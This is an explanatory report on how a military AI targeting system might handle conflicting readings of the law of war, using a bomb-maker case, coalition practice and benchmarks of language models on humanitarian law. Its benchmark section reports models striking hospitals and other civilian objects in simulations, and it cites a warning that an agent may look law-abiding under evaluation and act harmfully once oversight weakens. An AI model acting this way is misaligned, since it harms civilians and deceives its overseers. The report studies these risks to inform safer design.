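# How a military AI system should act when legal authorities disagree: the strictest reading, weighted readings, or human decision

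## Who interprets the law of war and where they disagree

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rules come from treaties, chiefly the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the Additional Protocols of 1977, and from custom, which is what states do out of a sense of legal obligation. The central rule for choosing targets is distinction, which allows attacks on fighters and military objectives but forbids deliberate attacks on civilians or civilian objects. Most of the time nobody disputes how the rule applies, such as when it allows an attack on an enemy tank or forbids one on a working primary school.

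No single body interprets international humanitarian law (IHL) for everyone. States write manuals for their forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have tasked with promoting IHL, publishes guidance. Courts and tribunals issue judgments. These authorities sometimes read the same sentence differently, so an attack can be lawful on one reading and unlawful on another.

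Human commanders have mostly handled legal disagreements by asking their own side's lawyers. A military AI system that picks out targets needs a more explicit procedure, because someone has to decide beforehand what it does when readings of the law conflict. It could follow the strictest-reading rule and act only if every reading it consults permits the act. It could follow a credence-weighted rule, which assigns each reading a credence (a probability from 0 to 1 that the reading is correct) and weights what is at stake under that reading accordingly. Or it could escalate, which means referring the case to a human with authority to decide it. How well any of these would work depends on the details of the disagreements and on who is disagreeing.

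### The legal weight of each authority

A state's manual governs that state's own forces. The US Department of Defense first issued its *Law of War Manual* in June 2015, and it serves as authoritative legal guidance for the department's personnel, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. It does not necessarily express the view of the whole US government, and it does not bind Danish or French pilots. A manual is also not an order to shoot. Soldiers also work under rules of engagement, which Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) defines as directives on when, where, how and against whom they may use force. These rules must stay within the law, and commanders often make them much stricter than the law requires.

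ICRC guidance is not legally binding. *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (Melzer, 2009) sets out the organisation's view of when civilians lose their protection from attack. It followed five meetings between 2003 and 2008, each attended by 40 to 50 legal experts. In the foreword, Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, writes that the positions are the ICRC's alone and that only treaties and state practice can make binding law. The guidance gains force when states adopt it, as Denmark has done in part in its military manual.

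A tribunal's judgment binds the parties to the case. International law has no general doctrine of precedent, so a ruling on one general's conduct does not oblige another state's army to adopt the judges' reasoning. Lawyers still cite these judgments widely. Melzer's footnotes cite the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia alongside Israel's Supreme Court and a US military commission.

One might expect the trouble to come from different treaties. The United States has never joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains most of the written rules on attacks in wars between states. According to Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024), a survey in an online publication of the US military academy at West Point, Turkey is the only other NATO member to have stayed out. But Washington accepts many of the Protocol's rules as custom, including the two at issue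 below. The Americans and the ICRC are working from nearly identical sentences and getting different answers. (Coalition partners have to fight alongside each other in spite of this, which they manage partly by declining particular missions.)

Authorities also change their positions. According to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Manual originally denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reversed that position in July 2023. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the new text recognises a presumption that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. That revision was the third since 2015 and appears to be the latest as of 2026. Human Rights Watch reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since removed senior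 military lawyers and replaced the judge advocates general, the top uniformed lawyers, of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Much of the Manual consists of broad standards that a lawyer has to apply to a case, so the same text may now lead to different advice, and a system given only the text would not reflect that change.

### Doubt about fact and doubt about law

IHL has a rule for resolving doubt about whether a person is a civilian, but not doubt about whether a civilian who makes bombs may be attacked. Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, an attacker who is unsure of a person's status must treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

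*Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Articles of War, 2025), by the law professor Charles Trumbull, illustrates factual doubt. Trumbull imagines a drone that loiters over an area and dives onto armoured vehicles. It recognises 99 percent of them but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. A commander could reduce the danger by flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and programming it to keep 500 feet away from every known school. With these precautions, the commander could reasonably judge the attack lawful, because IHL requires a reasonable, good-faith judgment on the information available, not certainty.

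More observation doesn't reduce doubt about law. Even if a military watches a workshop for a month and identifies everyone who visits it, US and ICRC lawyers will still disagree about whether the man working inside may be attacked. No article of Additional Protocol I instructs a commander to adopt the more protective reading when authorities differ. Article 50 covers doubt about whether a person is a civilian, but two lawyers can agree that a man is a civilian and still disagree about whether his work exposes him to attack.

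The ICRC comes closer to a general presumption. Melzer writes that where a civilian's conduct leaves doubt, the attacker must presume that the person is still protected. This advice is for a soldier applying the ICRC's criteria to unclear facts. A soldier whose own manual gives a clear answer has no doubt to resolve, even if the ICRC disagrees with the manual.

A contested case, then, is one in which the facts are agreed and the readings still give different verdicts.

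### The bomb-maker

Suppose a state is fighting an organised armed group. From weeks of surveillance, a targeting system nominates a man who assembles improvised explosive devices in a workshop inside the area of operations. He leaves the finished bombs on a shelf, and fighters from the group later collect them and decide for themselves where to plant them. He has never planted one, carries no weapon, holds no rank, and is not fighting when the system nominates him. He is alone in the building, so there are no bystanders to consider. The intelligence is good and undisputed.

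The law of war forbids attacks on civilians but lifts that protection "for such time" as a civilian joins directly in the fighting, which lawyers call direct participation in hostilities. The United States accepts this rule as customary law. No treaty defines direct participation, and the authorities disagree over what causal link it requires between an act and the resulting harm, how long the loss of protection lasts, and whether belonging to an armed group is enough by itself to lose protection.

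The ICRC's causation test is strict and requires the harm to follow from the person's act in one causal step. Melzer argues that if it were enough to "materially facilitate" harm, the whole war effort would count, and much of the civilian population would lose its protection. He writes that assembling and storing a bomb in a workshop may be connected to the eventual explosion through an unbroken chain of events, but only planting and detonating it cause the harm directly. On this reading, the man at the bench, whose case is very similar, keeps his protection.

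The US test is broader and covers acts that "effectively and substantially contribute to an adversary's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations". According to Articles of War, the United States would treat someone who makes improvised explosive devices in the area of operations as a direct participant.

Both tests have weaknesses. The ICRC's works well for an ordinary munitions plant, and its experts generally agreed that workers there only build up a party's capacity to do harm. But they split on whether a non-state group's bomb-making could in some circumstances count as preparation for a particular operation. Melzer accepts that loading bombs onto an aircraft is direct participation even if the mission is a day away and the crew will choose the target in flight. Bombs on a shelf are a similar case, except that they don't yet belong to a mission. That distinction is real, but it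 is a thin basis for deciding whether someone may be killed. The American test has the opposite weakness. It is hard to say where "sustain" stops, since the people who feed an armed group also sustain it.

The dispute over duration would remain even if everyone agreed about causation. The ICRC holds that a civilian loses protection for the length of each hostile act and regains it afterwards. Critics call this the "revolving door". Melzer accepts the term and insists that the effect is a deliberate part of IHL, since a civilian who has joined in before, perhaps under pressure, may not do so again, and nobody can reliably predict whether he will. The United States considers this approach unworkable in practice and holds that a person who commits a recurring series of qualifying acts is participating throughout, including between acts. So a lawyer could reject the one-step test, agree that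 bomb-making is direct participation, and still object to killing the bomb-maker when he is not making bombs.

Membership in an armed group is a separate basis for attacking a person. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015), members may be attacked at any time because the attacker may impute the group's hostile intent to them. The ICRC also requires a "continuous combat function", a lasting role that itself involves direct participation in hostilities. Making weapons outside specific operations does not qualify, so on this view a man could build bombs for the group full time for years and remain a civilian.

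Maddocks (2024), in *Membership in a Non-State Armed Group*, partly agrees with the American side of this argument. Maddocks, who served as a British Army lawyer before moving to West Point, notes that the ICRC classes bomb-makers as civilians even though their work is critical to a group's fighting, while soldiers in a state's logistics or intelligence units get no such protection. But she thinks the Manual goes too far in the other direction. Its signs of membership include entering a group's safehouses and travelling with its members to remote places, and the department supports them with US court cases about detention at Guantanamo Bay. The power to detain is wider than the power to kill, and the courts largely deferred to the government in those cases. Where an armed group governs territory, people with no military role may have little choice but to use its guesthouses and roads.

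Maddocks also judges that the overall US approach to membership does not differ significantly from that of many American allies. This is slightly at odds with the title of the survey "The United States and (Most of) the Rest", and usefully corrects the impression that title gives. The disagreement over the bomb-maker is not between one state and all the others.

Small differences in the facts determine whether the case is disputed. The verdicts below follow from the two sets of criteria and concern only whether an attacker may target the man himself.

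| The man's situation | US reading | ICRC reading |
|---|---|---|
| Building a device as part of an ambush planned for tonight | Lawful | Lawful |
| Building devices for the shelf | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Asleep at home between batches | Lawful | Unlawful |
| Asleep at home, but with a standing role planting bombs for the group | Lawful | Lawful |
| Retired, after an open and lasting break with the group | Unlawful | Unlawful |

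The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, and a single fact can resolve the disagreement. For example, an analyst might learn that tonight's ambush depends on the device now on the bench. Doubt about the law is distinct from doubt about the facts, but a system will often face both mixed together.

### What the courts have held

It would be convenient if the tribunals broke the tie. They have not, at least for this man.

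The judgment closest to the ICRC's position is *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik. The appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal decided it in July 2008. The judges agreed that treating the entire war effort as direct participation would go too far. They described direct participation as acts of war likely, by their nature or purpose, to cause actual harm to enemy personnel and equipment, and they accepted that it could be intermittent. Melzer cites the case repeatedly in support. But the case did not involve a bomb-maker, and the one-step formula appeared in the ICRC's guidance the following year.

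Israel's Supreme Court agrees partly with the ICRC and partly with the United States. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killing, *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*, it held that the words "for such time" reflect customary law, which is the ICRC's starting point. It counted someone who drives ammunition to the place where fighters will use it as a direct participant. It also held that a civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts, with short rests in between, loses protection for the whole chain, including the rests. That is close to the American position on duration. The court left intermediate cases to be decided one by one.

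A US military commission used narrower language than the Manual's in the 2007 proceedings against Salim Hamdan. It found that driving a vehicle carrying two surface-to-air missiles was direct participation in hostilities, and it stressed that the vehicle was close in time and place to ongoing combat. It is unclear whether a workshop with a shelf would meet that test.

So there is no tribunal reading of the bomb-maker's case for a system to consult, and a developer who entered one for either side would be making it up.

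Even a tribunal's clear ruling may be overturned on appeal. In April 2011 the trial chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, in part over the shelling of Knin and other towns in August 1995, and sentenced him to 24 years. Much of its reasoning on the shelling relied on a 200-metre threshold. The judges treated shells that fell within that distance of a legitimate target as aimed at that target, and shells that fell further away as evidence of an unlawful attack on the town. In November 2012 all five appeal judges agreed that the trial chamber had not justified the 200-metre figure. A majority of three to two also held that the finding of unlawful shelling could not be upheld without it, and acquitted him.

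Targeting software built around the 200-metre line in 2011 would have been out of date 19 months later, when the appeal judges rejected the line without giving another number. The disagreement was limited, since both chambers took it for granted that attacking civilians is forbidden and differed over how to prove an unlawful attack. But one judge's vote decided that question of proof for everyone who cites the judgment.

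### Objects that pay for a war

A second long-running disagreement concerns which objects may be attacked. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I limits military objectives to objects that make an "effective contribution to military action" and whose destruction offers a "definite military advantage". The United States accepts this definition. Everyone agrees that it covers tanks, arms factories, and apartments from which the enemy commands troops. The United States also includes objects that only sustain the war effort. The examples that have drawn the most attention are oil that the Islamic State sold and drug income that went to the Taliban.

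Legal authorities largely agree that a refinery may be attacked if it fuels an armed group's trucks. If the group instead sells the oil to pay its fighters, the American reading still permits an attack, but the mainstream reading does not. The 2016 text of the Department of Defense's Manual states that militaries have regarded oil refining and distribution facilities as military objectives, without distinguishing between the two situations.

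Articles of War presents the American case that sparing assets that keep an enemy in the fight makes no sense, and that striking them may shorten the war and so save civilians. Opponents answer that oil sales are too remote from the battlefield for the oil to contribute effectively to military action, and that destroying it will seldom bring a definite advantage. The opponents' argument seems stronger, because nearly every economy that a belligerent can tax sustains its war, and one could argue that striking nearly any target might shorten the conflict.

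This is the same dispute over causal steps, but with more steps involved. A bomb-maker is one handover away from the explosion, while the proceeds of an oil sale have to pass through a treasury, a payroll or an arms dealer first. A reasonable lawyer could therefore side with the United States on the bomb-maker and against it on the oil. A system that assigns credences has to attach each one to a particular reading of a particular rule, because a general score for how far to trust Washington or Geneva would get one of the two cases wrong.

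### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

"Military AI system" covers two quite different arrangements. A decision-support system recommends targets or courses of action for a human to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* explains that sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or some other signal, and the weapon fires when the signal matches a general target profile. A landmine is an autonomous weapon by that definition, which doesn't require AI. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that the boundary is still disputed, even inside the US government.

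Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in when someone must settle a legal disagreement. When a decision-support system nominates the bomb-maker, an officer reviews the nomination before any strike and can in principle settle the legal question then. The ICRC holds that users of an autonomous weapon must assess beforehand the lawfulness of every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and period of its activity. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore already have chosen a reading of the law.

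Militaries have mostly used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where no civilians are present. The authorities do not disagree about such targets, so for now the bomb-maker's case arises mainly in decision support. An autonomous weapon used against people like him would need a sensor profile that identifies someone who makes bombs for later use, which is hard to imagine. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

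## How a system can detect that legal readings conflict

None of the three rules works unless the system detects that a case is contested. The strictest-reading rule requires a verdict from every reading, the credence-weighted rule requires knowing which readings to weigh, and escalation requires a trigger. If the system classifies the bomb-maker as an ordinary lawful target, it will not consider which rule to apply.

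Detection takes four steps. People choose which authorities the system will consult and encode each authority's reading in a form that software can apply. The system then applies every reading to the same facts and compares the verdicts. The comparison needs only a few lines of code, and most mistakes happen in the earlier steps.

### Choosing and encoding the readings

The list of authorities determines which cases count as contested. A system that consults only the US Manual will find no conflict over the bomb-maker, but one that also consults the ICRC's guidance will. The list also needs dates. The Department of Defense largely removed a conflict over the presumption of civilian status when it revised the Manual in July 2023, so a system using an older copy would still report that conflict. Some authorities will not have addressed the case at all (no tribunal has ruled on a man quite like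 this one), so the software needs a value for "no reading" alongside "lawful" and "unlawful".

The ICRC's reading is fairly easy to encode. Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, set it out as three tests that an act must pass together. The act must be likely to cause enough harm of a military kind or to protected people and objects, it must cause that harm directly, and it must aim to support one side against another (the "belligerent nexus"). There are two ways to pass the causation test, which gives a short logical formula:

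direct participation = harm AND nexus AND (one causal step OR integral part of a concrete, coordinated operation)

A programmer could easily get the causation test wrong by having the system ask whether the harm would have happened without the act. On the ICRC's account, a person who finances weapons may be indispensable to an attack and still keep his protection, while a lookout at an ambush participates directly even if the ambush could have gone ahead without him. The delay between act and harm is not a reliable test either, because someone who lays a mine can be a direct participant however long it takes to explode.

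The bomb-maker passes the tests for harm and nexus but fails both branches of causation. He also has no continuous combat function, so the ICRC reading returns "unlawful", while the broader US test returns "lawful". The system now has a contested case and can record which parts of the two readings produced the conflict.

A device meant for tonight's ambush would satisfy the "integral part" branch, and the legal readings would no longer conflict. When nobody knows what the device is for, a programmer who follows the ICRC's advice to presume protection in cases of doubt will have the test return "unlawful". The system will then report a legal conflict that another week of surveillance might resolve. It would be better to return "unknown" and name the missing fact.

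The US reading is harder to encode because of words like "substantially". Someone has to decide how much is substantial, and that decision is itself an interpretation of the Manual. Numbers don't remove the difficulty. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (2022), sketch a hypothetical targeting system in which learned components, such as neural networks, estimate the facts and a separate component applies explicit legal tests, so that a person can see which test an attack failed. Their test for proportionality, the rule against attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, is

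IH / MA ≤ p

where IH is the expected incidental harm to civilians, MA is the anticipated military advantage, and p is the point at which harm becomes excessive. The framework has a single p, because Kwik and colleagues treat the legal requirements as universal. The rule may be universal, but two authorities could apply it with different thresholds. If one drew the line at 0.5 and the other at 0.8, an attack with a ratio of 0.6 would be contested. IHL supplies no value for p, and Kwik and colleagues accept that human commanders make this comparison without numbers. A programmer would have to invent one, and the fate of the 200-metre line in the *Gotovina* case is a warning against that.

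An encoded reading will also produce results for cases that the authority never considered. Saito and colleagues describe a civilian hacker who gives a team of AI agents a goal and leaves them to plan and carry out the attacks. The harm takes more than one causal step, and the "integral part" branch assumes that the other participants are human, so the formula classes the hacker with weapons producers, who keep their protection. Saito and colleagues think this result conflicts with the purpose of the test, and a system should be slow to report it as the ICRC's considered view.

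### A store of duties and permissions

Encoding one dispute by hand is manageable, but a military that wanted to cover much of IHL would need an organised store of readings. Nanda, Marcos and Schutz Veiga, in *When AI Should Refuse to Decide* (2026), describe such a store for three treaties on marine biodiversity, with 377 expert-annotated provisions. Each entry records who holds a legal position, whom it affects, and which of the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's eight types it belongs to, such as duties, powers or liberties (freedoms to do something). For example, a rule that certain genetic resources must go into public repositories is recorded as a duty of the states that joined the treaty, with a matching claim for those who have a stake in the resources.

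On the US reading, the attacker has a liberty to attack the bomb-maker, and on the ICRC reading, the attacker has a duty not to. These are opposites in Hohfeld's scheme, so a program can find the conflict by looking for entries that give the same actor opposite positions on the same act. But the database would have to contain readings, not just treaty articles. The biodiversity treaties diverge because their texts and scope differ, whereas the United States and the ICRC start from nearly the same sentence. A database of treaty text would hold one entry for both of them and show no conflict.

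Finding the right entries is the weak point. Four language models searched the biodiversity store for the provisions relevant to 15 legal questions. Of the provisions the best model retrieved, 77 percent were relevant (its precision), but it found only 53 percent of the relevant provisions (its recall). Recall matters more here, because a program can't compare entries it hasn't found. If a conflict depends on two entries and the model has an independent 53 percent chance of finding each, it will find both about 28 percent of the time. About half the time it will find only one and present a contested question as settled.

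The real misses clustered among conditional duties that involved several actors and were scattered across the treaties, which is where the treaties interact in the most complicated ways. The test had only fifteen questions, though, and a store of disputed readings on targeting might be short enough for the system to apply every entry to every nomination. That would remove the retrieval problem, but the system would cover only the disputes that lawyers had thought to enter.

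Nanda and colleagues propose that such a system should have three possible outputs: a definite answer, a presentation of the competing obligations, or a warning that the search may be incomplete. To support the warning, the program runs a check that takes little computation. If one provision cites another, it checks whether it has retrieved both. Their worked example of these outputs shows that the format is workable, but not how often a system would choose the right output.

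### A panel of interpreters

A second approach looks for disagreement directly and could find disputes that nobody had entered. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, gave the same rule and the same scenario to a panel of "reasonable interpreters" and measured how widely the verdicts spread. To count as reasonable, an interpreter must rely on the text of the rule, have legal or practical support for its method, and reason consistently. In the experiments the interpreters were language models. The measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy:

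D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of the panel that gives verdict y, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a unanimous panel scores 0 and an evenly divided one scores 1. For a panel of five that splits 3 to 2:

D = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971

A 4 to 1 split scores 0.722, so an alarm set at 0.9 would not go off, even though one dissenting reading is enough to stop an attack under the strictest-reading rule.

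A study by He and colleagues had five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families apply 56 rules to real conversations between users and chatbots. The rules were adapted from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its model Claude. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. On the five most divisive rules, telling every model to use the same method of interpretation usually reduced the disagreement. Without such instructions, the models tended to read the rules broadly, though this varied with the model and the rule. In targeting, that tendency could permit more attacks if applied to "direct participation" and fewer if applied to civilian protection.

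Rewriting the rules reduced disagreement further. One rule required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty. After a revision changed this to "not promote or condone", average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule does seem to require less. A defence ministry could reword its own manual to remove a conflict, but it could not reword the ICRC's guidance.

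The bigger limitation is that models on a panel are not legal authorities. Five models with similar training could all choose the ICRC's view of the bomb-maker, producing an entropy of 0, even though the United States disagrees. Credences also need a basis other than the vote, because a 3 to 2 split does not justify a credence of 0.6 in the majority's reading.

### Unsettled law and unsure models

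A panel may split because the law is unsettled or because the models haven't learned it, a distinction that Nanda and colleagues stress. A model's uncertainty is a gap in its knowledge, which more data or a better model may close. For example, a hospital does not lose its protection under the Geneva Conventions by treating wounded soldiers, so a model that is unsure about this needs to learn the rule. Legal indeterminacy is a property of the law, so a lawyer who had read everything would still find that the authorities disagree about the bomb-maker.

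If a system treats gaps in its own legal knowledge as a legal dispute, it will send settled cases to a busy officer or hold back a lawful attack. If it gives a confident answer where authorities differ, it will hide the dispute. The second error seems more dangerous because nobody has a reason to check the answer. A confidence score doesn't help much in telling ignorance from dispute. A model may give a 50 percent chance that an attack is lawful because it failed to retain the rule, or because it accurately reflects a division among authorities.

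Running the panel separately for each authority would help distinguish disagreement between the authorities from disagreement among the models. Suppose five models apply the US Manual to the bomb-maker and all answer "lawful", then apply the ICRC's guidance and all answer "unlawful". The ten verdicts have an entropy of 1, but the entropy within each group is 0, so all of the disagreement is between the authorities. Now suppose the models split 3 to 2 for "lawful" under the Manual and 3 to 2 for "unlawful" under the guidance. The ten verdicts again have an entropy of 1, but the entropy within each group is 0.971, so only 0.029 comes from the difference between the authorities.

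In the second case the models cannot apply either text consistently, and it would be premature to attribute their disagreement to the law. The method can fail, since competent lawyers might also disagree over a word like "sustain" in the Manual, and five models can make the same mistake. But it at least keeps a system from assuming that lawyers disagree whenever the models do.

### How well language models apply IHL

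Both approaches are more useful if the underlying models can apply IHL. The most informative test so far is *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945 and scored how often each model's recommendation complied with the legal constraints in the scenario.

| Type of model | Models and compliance scores |
|---|---|
| Closed | Claude Opus 4.6 (92.0%), GPT-5.4 Pro (88.5%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (85.0%) |
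| Large open | DeepSeek-V3.2 (82.2%), Qwen3.5-397B (79.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (75.6%) |
| Small, able to run on a laptop | Qwen3.5-4B (38.5%), Phi-3 Mini (35.0%), Llama-3.2-3B (31.0%) |

Models that named fewer of the relevant constraints also violated more of them, which suggests that they mostly failed to notice the law. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected. Compression, which lets a model run on lighter hardware, lowered scores further, to 7.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Reasoning before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that supported it. Li and colleagues ran these tests in January and February 2026, and newer models probably do better.

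Two of the other findings bear on detection. When Li and colleagues inserted contradictory intelligence reports, the models tended to follow one report and ignore the contradiction. Those conflicts were about facts, but a model that treated legal readings the same way would pick one and not mention the other. The second finding comes from having language models judge the answers using checklists that three experts in military law had drawn up from IHL. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the judges agreed with human experts 88.9 percent of the time with the checklists and 71.1 percent without them, so a panel of models interpreting the law unaided would be rather unreliable.

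A model that picks the right rule on a written test may still fail to follow it in a crisis. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military documents, and average scores ran from 81.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 percent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which one model controlled six fictional nations over 14 turns and chose from a menu that included diplomacy, strikes on military targets, and strikes on hospitals and refugee camps. GPT-4o attacked at least one purely civilian object in about a third of its runs, compared with 16.7 percent for Gemini-2.5 and 66.7 percent for LLaMA-3.1.

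Refusals are also a poor guide. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight leading models requests that explicitly violated IHL, and most refused, but with varying clarity and consistency. A refusal also may not reflect a legal judgment. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the closed models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any set in post-Soviet Eurasia, where the violence was comparable. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that an AI agent may appear law-abiding during an evaluation and behave harmfully once oversight weakens.

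Scores may also fall when a test demands more legal reasoning. In the related field of human rights law, *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) used scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals, and overall scores ranged from only 0.339 to 0.577. The subject and scoring are different, so this is only a hint that multiple-choice results overstate the models' ability.

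### Whether any test covers contested cases

None of these tests measures whether a model notices that legal authorities disagree. Mavi and colleagues used requests that were overt violations, and the *WARBENCH* checklists fix the correct answer in advance. Johns and colleagues tied each question to a single document so that authorities would not mix, then removed questions on which their reviewers disagreed. Those choices are sensible for building a reliable answer key, but they exclude cases like the bomb-maker's.

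Drinkall comes closest, by counting strikes on "dual-use" objects such as power stations and railway stations without calling them unlawful. The three models averaged about 15 to 17 such strikes per simulation. Most of these strikes are doubtful because of questions of fact rather than conflicting legal readings. Whether a power station is a lawful target usually depends on who uses the electricity and how many civilians the attack would harm.

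*Poli-Bias* (2026) swaps the states in an otherwise identical scenario and compares the model's answers. In one example, a bomb aimed at a single suspected militant kills 106 civilians. The model condemned the attack whether the attacker was Saudi Arabia or Yemen, but in the Yemeni version it first questioned the premise. The attack is a clear violation, so the example doesn't test contested law. The technique would still be useful for checking a detector, because a verdict that changes only when the attacking state changes is evidence of bias in the model rather than a dispute among lawyers.

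The gap is unlikely to close by itself. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that the safety tests AI companies use to decide whether a model is fit to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

A basic test of detection would not be hard to write, and could start with the bomb-maker's five possible situations, from building for tonight's ambush to retirement. For each, the model would output the US verdict, the ICRC verdict and whether the two conflict. Only two situations are contested (building bombs to stockpile and sleeping between batches), so a model would fail if it flagged all five or none.

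## Following the strictest reading

Once a system has detected a conflict between readings, the simplest course is to act only where they agree. Suppose the system consults n readings, and let Pᵢ be the set of acts that reading i permits. The strictest-reading rule allows only the acts that belong to every one of these sets, in other words their intersection:

S = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

A single objection removes an act from S, the set of permitted acts. An authority with no reading of the case is left out, because the rule would forbid almost everything if silence counted as an objection.

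An army that has found the bomb-maker has options besides killing him or leaving him alone. The table shows how the two readings apply to five options.

| Option | US reading | ICRC reading | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target the man at his bench | Lawful | Unlawful | No |
| Capture him | Lawful | Lawful | Yes |
| Destroy the workshop while it is empty | Lawful | Lawful | Yes |
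| Destroy the workshop with him inside | Lawful | Lawful if his death would not be excessive | Probably |
| Keep watching | Lawful | Lawful | Yes |

The fourth option is awkward because a system that follows the strictest reading might refuse to target the man but approve a strike on his workshop that is expected to kill him. Everyone accepts that an arms factory is a military objective, and a workshop with bombs in it is an arms factory on a small scale. On the ICRC's reading the man inside is still a civilian, so an attacker has to weigh his expected death against the military advantage of destroying the bombs. Melzer treats the civilian driver of an ammunition truck far from the front in the same way. If nobody else is in the building, a commander could well decide that one death is not excessive. Lawyers take the distinction between targeting the man and targeting the bombs seriously,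 but a designer who expects the strictest reading to keep the man alive should know that it may not.

### The case for the rule

The main argument for following the strictest reading is that nobody can undo a wrongful killing, whereas an army that wrongly spares a bomb-maker can still attack him later. But the deaths his bombs cause are also irreversible, so the argument is strongest when waiting puts few other people at risk. The ICRC's reading partly addresses this concern, because it too permits the attack if he is building bombs for an ambush tonight. The hard cases involve bombs that fighters will almost certainly use, at a time and place nobody yet knows. In those cases, the ICRC's reading protects the bomb-maker but leaves the people his bombs could later kill at risk.

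The rule also doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely each authority is to be right, such as whether the ICRC's chance is 40 or 60 percent. It is unclear how anyone would check such an estimate. When the system blocks an attack, it can identify the reading that prohibits the attack, and a lawyer can look it up.

The strictest reading also offers legal safety. An act in S is lawful on every reading consulted, so a state can defend it before any of those authorities. How much this protection matters depends on where the state may have to answer for its conduct. Goddard (2017), in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*, compares states that have nearly the same human rights obligations but face different consequences for breaching them. The European Court of Human Rights can issue a binding judgment against a member state, while the findings of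 the UN Human Rights Committee are not formally binding. A government that answers to the European court therefore has more reason to accept the extra caution. The protection does not extend to factual errors, such as surveillance that identifies the wrong man.

### How coalitions handle conflicting readings

Human forces have dealt with this problem for decades, because allies often fight together under different readings of the law. Goddard, a Royal Navy barrister, describes two approaches, which Zwanenburg (2014), in *International humanitarian law interoperability in multinational operations*, calls maximalist and minimalist. The maximalist approach applies the strictest-reading rule to an alliance. All members follow common rules, and the most restrictive member's position defines each rule. Under the minimalist approach, the coalition as a whole forbids only what every member forbids,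 and each state further restricts its own forces. The coalition can do anything in the union of its members' sets of permitted acts, P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ Pₙ, provided that the state carrying out the act permits it.

Goddard regards both as extremes and finds that coalitions usually settle somewhere between them, sharing more rules the more closely their forces work together. Shared rules are simpler, but they can stop a state from doing something it considers lawful even when no other state would be responsible for it. Two armies can also apply the same shared rule differently.

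Zwanenburg knew of no multinational operation that had required all its members to follow the legal framework of the most restrained member. A likely reason was that states feared others would treat their restraint as an admission that the law required it. However, coalitions have accepted common limits on particular issues. In July 2009, the NATO commander in Afghanistan restricted air strikes and artillery more than the law required for all the forces under him. He did this to keep the support of the population, but it also made the forces' practice more uniform.

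NATO's supreme commander in Europe, the American general John Craddock, had earlier tried to loosen the rules in Afghanistan. He issued guidance that allowed troops to attack drug producers and facilities without evidence that each one was a military objective. Like the Islamic State's oil, the drugs were linked to the fighting through money. The German general who received the guidance reportedly thought it violated IHL, several participating states objected, and NATO withdrew it.

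More often, states use national caveats, which are declarations that their own forces will not do something the common plan permits. Caveats annoy commanders, who have to keep a table of who may do what, but they let a cautious state approve a plan it could not carry out in full.

The "red card" serves the same purpose for individual missions. A red-card holder is an officer who can veto a mission on behalf of their state. According to Goddard, the coalition commander usually considers a proposed strike in parallel with the red-card holders of every state whose personnel or equipment would take part. Each needs the intelligence and legal advice to decide on the strike.

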